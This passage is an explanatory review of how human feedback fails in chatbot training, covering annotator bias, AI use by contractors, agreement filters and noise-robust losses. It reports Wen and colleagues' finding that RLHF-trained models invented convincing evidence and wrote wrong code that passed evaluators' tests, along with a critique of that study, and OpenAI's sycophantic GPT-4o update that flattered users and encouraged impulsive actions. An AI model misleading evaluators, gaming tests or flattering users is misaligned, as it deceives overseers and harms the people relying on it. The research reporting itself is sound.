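Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to detect. In a reading task, a model based on Llama 2 answered two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to decide which answer was right. They had three minutes and could consult the passage. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. The researchers paid more for correct judgements.

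The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements on the same kind of task and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

| Task and reward | Increase in answers people accepted | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
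|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF hardly improved the models' actual accuracy. After it, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. The programming model wrote tangled code, and its wrong programs could still pass every test an evaluator wrote. Lack of effort doesn't explain the results, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF.

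Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the training. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the training code cut the stories to about 480 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the chatbot could rarely learn the right answer. The reward models received none of the story, so they could only score how plausible the chatbot's argument sounded.

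When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but the original restrictions, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three setups and did not have people judge the results.

Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes the original team's reply. They say that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The second point fairly describes much annotation work, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the chatbot, which then had little chance of earning its reward by answering correctly.

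The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does to a model. It better supports the narrower conclusion that a model may learn to persuade when training can't reward it for being right. The critics would be somewhat surprised if shortened texts explained most of the programming result, but the reward in that task came from software tests, not human feedback. The critique doesn't affect the finding that evaluators accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers about the stories even before RLHF.

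### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a shared error on a much larger scale when it trained on feedback from users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update that the company released on 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Training had included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

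Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its change in tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for it. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. OpenAI released it and later called that the wrong decision.

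By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night, to limit the harm, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It then added sycophancy to its release checks and promised to give more weight to testers' impressions.

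A thumbs-up comes from the person the chatbot has agreed with, a weakness that paid comparisons partly avoid. It also records whether the user liked a response at the time, before they could find out whether the advice was good. The trial with users couldn't reveal this problem because it relied partly on the same buttons and on users' preferences between responses.

The thumbs data may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", but it published no experiment that removed only the thumbs data.

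### Whether corrections have the same biases

The experiments on confidence, agreement and persuasion in this section collected choices, ratings and verdicts, but no corrections. Wen and colleagues leave open whether annotators would be harder to mislead if they gave more detailed feedback.

Confident wording probably affects corrections too, because an editor has to find a mistake before fixing it. The closest evidence comes from Hosking and colleagues, whose second group looked specifically for errors, as an editor would, and still missed more of them in assertive responses. When annotators rank responses, they may prefer a confident false one to a hesitant true one, and training then rewards the false claim. If an editor overlooks a false claim, it stays in both the original and the edited version. Training on the edited text then reinforces the claim, but training on a preference pair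 made from the two versions mostly doesn't.

A preference for length may affect rankings and edits differently, because adding text takes more work than clicking on the longer response. On Nvidia's HelpSteer3 project, careless editors shortened responses, while careful ones tended to lengthen them. A model trained on careful edits could therefore learn to write longer responses, though nobody has shown how much of the added text was useful.

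Adding flattery also takes effort, and a paid editor has little reason to praise a stranger. The editor may still leave flattery that is already in the draft, because editors tend to keep much of a draft. People who edit responses for their own use are more likely to introduce the bias themselves, for example by changing response A to match their belief that water boils at 100 °C everywhere.

Researchers could test these predictions by putting the same false claim in confident and hesitant drafts, or by adding praise to some drafts. One group of annotators would then rank the drafts while another edited them.

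## Detecting and reducing poor annotation

Even careful annotators share biases, but some poor feedback comes from people who let a chatbot do the work, click at random or choose badly on purpose. Developers try to keep this feedback out of the training data and to limit the damage from any that gets in.

### Contractors removed for using AI

In September 2026, Cox reported for 404 Media that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Two of the three contractors he interviewed about OpenAI's rules confirmed this. One said using AI was the surest way to get removed quickly and that reviewers had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands, which is too vague to give a rate. Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

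On OpenAI's projects, reviewers check other contractors' work. An internal document forbids them to use AI detection tools, which it calls unreliable, so they look for patterns such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Reviewers are also forbidden to use AI themselves, even Grammarly or machine translation, and to tell annotators what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

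Even an accurate AI detector can wrongly flag many annotators, which is a good reason to distrust detectors. Suppose 80 of 1,000 annotators use AI, and a detector flags 90% of them but also 5% of everyone else. It will flag 72 people who used AI and 46 who didn't, so nearly two in five of those flagged will be innocent. Human reviewers also make false accusations, and annotators can't easily answer an accusation without knowing the evidence for it.

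Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told 404 Media that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating responses. But they added that "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse", according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

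Suppose careful annotators choose response A over response B 80% of the time. If one annotator in ten chooses at random instead, A's share falls to 77%. If that annotator always picks B, it falls to 72%. Sabotage does more harm than guessing, but most judgements still favour A. Sabotage is also easier to detect, because someone who always picks the worse response agrees with careful colleagues only 20% of the time, while someone who guesses agrees 50% of the time. The risk is greater on projects that collect only one judgement per item, because no other annotator can outvote the saboteur.

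### How common AI use is

The published measurements of language model use come from crowd workers who wrote short texts, not from annotators training chatbots. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a language model when summarising research abstracts.

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, July 2023) found a rate of AI use of about 30% for the same kind of task on Prolific, a platform for academic research. Asking workers directly not to use AI and showing them the text as an image cut the estimated rate from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking workers whether they had used AI was less useful, since only 11 of the 31 people whose work showed strong signs of it, such as text copied from ChatGPT's interface,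 admitted it.

Xu and Malkin (2026) give a newer estimate in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, based on a survey about drones they ran in July and August 2025. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk for admitting they used AI or for suspicious copying and pasting, such as pasting in an answer to every open question.

The Prolific figure represents only four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. Some of the Mechanical Turk figure may reflect coordinated accounts, because 40.8% of participants there had closely related internet addresses. Xu and Malkin also had no way to confirm who had used AI. But the gap between the platforms is too large to be due to chance, which suggests that recruitment matters a great deal. Neither figure measures the rate among specialists hired through a broker.

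The study also casts doubt on speed as a sign of AI use. Participants suspected of using AI took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. Yet OpenAI's reviewers include speed among the signs they look for, and many researchers rely on it too. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written responses from crowd workers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written responses, 28 named unusually fast work as a sign. Very fast work is still worth checking, but it may be better evidence of carelessness than of AI use.

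Trying to prevent AI use doesn't necessarily produce careful work either. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI. Useless responses, such as "yes" in reply to an open question, also became common, making up 29.4% of the total.

AI-written text can even be better by some measures. In the July 2023 study, the summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues classified as AI-written kept 40.1% of the essential keywords, compared with 31.2% for the others, but the AI-written summaries were much more alike. For chatbot feedback, the main problem is that the developer pays for human judgement but gets feedback generated by another model.

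Most of these signs appear only in what annotators write. An annotator who asks a chatbot to compare two responses and then clicks on the chatbot's choice leaves no text to inspect. Annotation software can record when someone leaves the page, but this was an unreliable sign in Xu and Malkin's survey, since people switch tabs for many other reasons.

### Entry tests, known answers and repeated items

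Entry tests, like those for Nvidia's HelpSteer project, screen out people who lack the language skills or knowledge for the work, or who haven't understood the guidelines. The tests can't show whether someone will stay careful through months of repetitive work, and a candidate may use AI to pass them. A good record doesn't guarantee good work either. Xu and Malkin accepted only people with an approval rate above 98%, including those on Mechanical Turk.

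Developers can check annotators during a project by mixing in items with known answers. Someone who guesses on five pairs has a 3% chance of getting them all right. These items can also reveal errors that annotators share, which comparing annotators with each other can't. If a developer includes responses A and B as a test, everyone who believes water boils at 100 °C on a mountain will fail, even if they are the majority.

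Only 67.4% of the participants whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the others. Three current chatbots all answered it correctly, so some people probably used AI for the written questions and clicked through the rest without reading.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that preference items usually have no true label, so an annotator who disagrees with an expert may be just as careful. They propose repeating items to check whether each annotator judges them the same way each time.

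In their model, an annotator either judges an item carefully or tosses a coin. Suppose careful annotators agree with an expert on 75% of pairs. Someone who is careful only half the time will agree on 62.5%, and detecting that difference with reasonable confidence takes about 60 expert-checked items. If careful annotators always repeat their own choices when shown a pair again, the half-careful one will do so only 62.5% of the time. That annotator has less than a 1% chance of repeating ten choices in a row, so ten repeated items can reveal more than dozens of expert checks.

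In the three-day test described earlier, people repeated only 68% of their choices about answers to their own questions, so a strict rule requiring consistent choices would also remove careful people. Repeating comparisons also fails to catch people who follow a fixed bad rule, such as always choosing the longer response, or who remember what they chose before.

Developers can also tie annotators' pay to the results of checks on their work. Liu and colleagues compare a bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Both fall short of what a developer could achieve if it could observe quality perfectly. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n under steadily rising pay, where n is the number of checked items, but only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus. Going from 100 checks to 400 would therefore cut the shortfall to a quarter under steadily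 rising pay, but only to about 44% under the bonus. This theoretical result assumes that annotators choose the level of effort that gives them the best balance between pay and effort.

### Collecting several judgements and discarding some

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives unusually specific rules for combining these checks. At least three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more annotators rated it. Each sample had 3.41 annotators on average, which implies that about a fifth needed the extra ratings.

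Nvidia kept the three annotations that agreed most, as it did in its later datasets. Scale AI reviewed each annotation at least twice, as it had for HelpSteer, and removed the work of annotators it considered untrustworthy or who often disagreed with others. Finally, Nvidia dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which the helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. The two companies discarded about half of all annotations. Dropping outliers and disputed samples would account for only about a fifth, so they must have removed the rest at other stages, including the reviews.

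The table shows agreement at three points, measured by a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early annotations | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.342 |
| After improvements during collection | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.536 |
| After the final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.548 |

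Some of the improvement was probably real, because the team also clarified the guidelines, for instance on how to rate responses to unclear prompts. But filters that discard disagreement raise kappa automatically. If five people each toss a coin to choose between two responses, at least three will make the same choice, so keeping the three that agree most gives perfect agreement by chance.

A scale with more options weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, but they calculated it after dropping outliers and pairs with large disagreements, which they give as one reason the figure is so high. The 0.89 describes how clean the finished dataset is, and it isn't comparable with the 0.43 for experts' unfiltered judgements.

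The effect on a trained model is better evidence. A Llama 3 70B reward model scored 88.8 on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, compared with 66.1 after training on the original HelpSteer, which had more responses but only one annotator for each. HelpSteer2 also used responses from a wider range of better models, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the extra checks.

A second reviewer catches mistakes such as a rating that contradicts the guidelines, but misses errors that they share with the annotator. Written reasons make the review more useful by showing what the annotator was thinking. HelpSteer3-Preference asked for a reason of 10 to 50 words for each choice, which discourages people from clicking without reading. However, annotators can invent a reason afterwards, and they may use AI to write it.

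### How agreement filters delete minority views

Suppose one person in five prefers response B for a good reason, such as a different view of what would help a grieving user. Five annotators judge each of many similar pairs, and the developer keeps the three judgements that agree most. Judgements for B are kept only when at least three of the five annotators choose it, which happens 5.8% of the time. The filter therefore cuts B's share of the data from 20% to 5.8% by removing judgements that were not mistakes.

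Removing annotators entirely for low agreement also discards their judgements on questions where they had no unusual views. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering by consistency reversed 18.6% of majority labels for harmful prompts.

Wang and colleagues chose the two-point limit for HelpSteer2 partly because annotators can differ over taste without misunderstanding the task. A developer could also read the written reasons before discarding an outlier. It makes sense to keep the vote of someone who rejects response B because "the boiling point falls with altitude", but probably not that of someone who writes "good answer" about every response. This takes more reviewing time, but only on disputed items.

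### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Instead of removing annotators, developers can give some of them less influence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a version of the Bradley-Terry model with a separate reliability, βⱼ, for each annotator j:

P(annotator j chooses A over B) = σ(βⱼ(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward gap is 2, an annotator with βⱼ = 1 chooses A 88% of the time, one with βⱼ = 0.2 chooses it 60% of the time, and one with βⱼ = 0 guesses. An annotator who deliberately picks the worse response would have a negative βⱼ. At βⱼ = −1, they would choose A only 12% of the time, and a model that allowed for negative values could learn from their choices by reversing them.

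*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates annotators' reliability and the correct labels together. It assumes that each pair of responses has a hidden true label, which says either that one response is better or that the two are equal. For each possible true label, it estimates how often each annotator chooses the first response, the second or a tie. This can distinguish someone who calls too many pairs ties from someone who often picks the wrong winner. The method alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating reliability, using each to improve the other. It then gives more consistent labels more weight in training.

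For example, suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first chooses A and the other two choose B. If their mistakes are independent and there are no ties, the odds in favour of A are:

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

A is therefore the better response with a probability of 80%, even though it lost the vote.

The method assumes that a true preference exists, which is doubtful for questions of value. It can also rate annotators as reliable because they make the same errors. If two of three annotators share the same false beliefs about cooking at altitude, they will keep agreeing with each other, and the method will rate the third as unreliable. Including items with known answers would help, because they test annotators against something other than each other's opinions.

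### A loss that expects some wrong labels

Most preference datasets have too few judgements from each annotator to estimate individual reliability. A simpler method assumes that a fixed fraction of labels, ε, is wrong at random. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced rDPO, a loss that cancels the effect of these errors on average.

Let L(A) be the ordinary DPO loss when the label favours A, and L(B) the loss when it favours B. The corrected loss, L*, should give the right answer once we average over correct and flipped labels:

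(1 − ε) L*(A) + ε L*(B) = L(A)

The same must hold with A and B swapped. Solving the two equations gives:

L*(A) = [(1 − ε) L(A) − ε L(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

If A's reward is 0.8 higher than B's, L(A) is 0.37 and L(B) is 1.17. With ε at 0.2, L*(A) is 0.10 and L*(B) is 1.44. When A is truly better, 80% of labels favour A and 20% favour B, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 1.44 = 0.37, the same as the ordinary loss without any flips.

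Over many labels, if a share q favours A, the correction makes training behave as if the share were (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε). The table applies this formula to four cases with ε = 0.2.

| What happened | Labels for A | Gap with ordinary loss | Share after correction | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% prefer A, and 20% of labels flip at random | 74% | 1.05 | 90% | 2.20 |
| 90% prefer A, but only 5% of labels flip | 86% | 1.82 | 110% | No limit |
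| 70% prefer A, 30% truly prefer B, and no labels flip | 70% | 0.85 | 83% | 1.61 |
| 60% share a false belief and choose B | 40% | −0.41 | 33% | −0.69 |

In the first row, the errors are random and the developer knows their rate, so the correction recovers the true 90%. In the second, the developer has overestimated the error rate and gets an impossible share, so training can widen the gap without limit. This can easily happen when the developer uses a single ε for the whole dataset, because annotators make fewer errors on clear pairs than on close ones. In the third row, the formula treats some genuine minority preferences as errors.

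The last row shows the most serious failure. The correction assumes that the majority is right and that some of the minority chose the wrong answer by accident. When most annotators believe that water boils at 100 °C everywhere, the correction makes that false answer look even better than the raw votes did. No loss based only on the votes could fix this, because a shared mistake produces the same data as a shared preference.

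The correction is also unreliable for individual pairs. Most pairs have only one label, and the corrected loss keeps falling as the gap in favour of that label grows. A model that memorises its training pairs can therefore assign increasing confidence to the wrong labels.

*Provably Robust DPO* reports that rDPO handled wrong labels better than ordinary DPO in tests on film-review sentiment and Anthropic's public preference data. *CompassDPO* (2026) compared several methods after flipping up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset. Ordinary DPO was highly sensitive to the flips. Both rDPO and cDPO, which treats every label as having some chance of being wrong, degraded more slowly, but their results still dropped noticeably at the higher rates. CompassDPO's own method did best at every rate. It limits the parts of each update that conflict with the model's current ranking or come from a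 few extreme examples. Because the test flipped labels at random, it doesn't show whether any of these methods would work when annotators share a bias.

### AI help for annotators

Warning annotators about a specific mistake in a response could prevent an error that statistics can't correct afterwards. In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that wrote critiques of ChatGPT's code to help annotators find bugs. If a critique of response B mentioned that the boiling point falls with altitude, an annotator who believed otherwise might look it up. But a critique can describe a fault that doesn't exist, and an annotator who can't check the claim may mark down a correct response.

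A model influences annotators more when it suggests the judgement itself. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested such suggestions with 410 crowd workers, who made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks. Workers who saw the suggestions felt more confident but were not faster. They often accepted the suggestions, which moved their labels closer to the model's own.

This also distorted the evaluation of models, which appeared far more accurate when scored against the assisted labels than against labels from unaided people. For some labels, the F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56. The experiment tested suggested labels, not critiques, and a critique that points to a checkable fact may steer people's opinions less.

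The developer knows about AI help of this kind, so it can withhold the suggestions on a random sample of items and measure how much they change people's choices. It can't make that comparison for the secret chatbot use that gets contractors dismissed.

### Dividing the work between people and AI judges

Developers can also use people's judgements to guide AI judges. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models labelled preference pairs, following nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators. Their instructions also included up to eight examples from a trusted set of labelled pairs, and notes on matters such as how objective or controversial the task was. For more complex tasks, the researchers added stronger models, some of which could search the web. With this method, a mistake in a single trusted label can affect many AI judgements.

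Another option is to have AI judges label every pair and send only the doubtful ones to people. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues estimated, having people judge 10,000 pairs would cost $13,000. Having AI judges label all of them and people judge only 2,000 would cost less than $3,000.

Choosing the right 2,000 pairs is difficult. A natural rule is to pick those on which several AI judges disagree, but this misses the errors that all the judges make. If the AI labels are wrong on 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs, and the judges disagree on half of those, people will see 500 of the errors and miss the other 500. People may also disagree with each other most on the pairs they do see.

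Also checking a random sample of the pairs on which the judges agreed would show roughly how many errors they had missed, though it would not find them all. In this example, 200 such pairs would contain about 12 errors. The people checking them should make their own choices before they see the AI's verdict, because otherwise they may just accept it.
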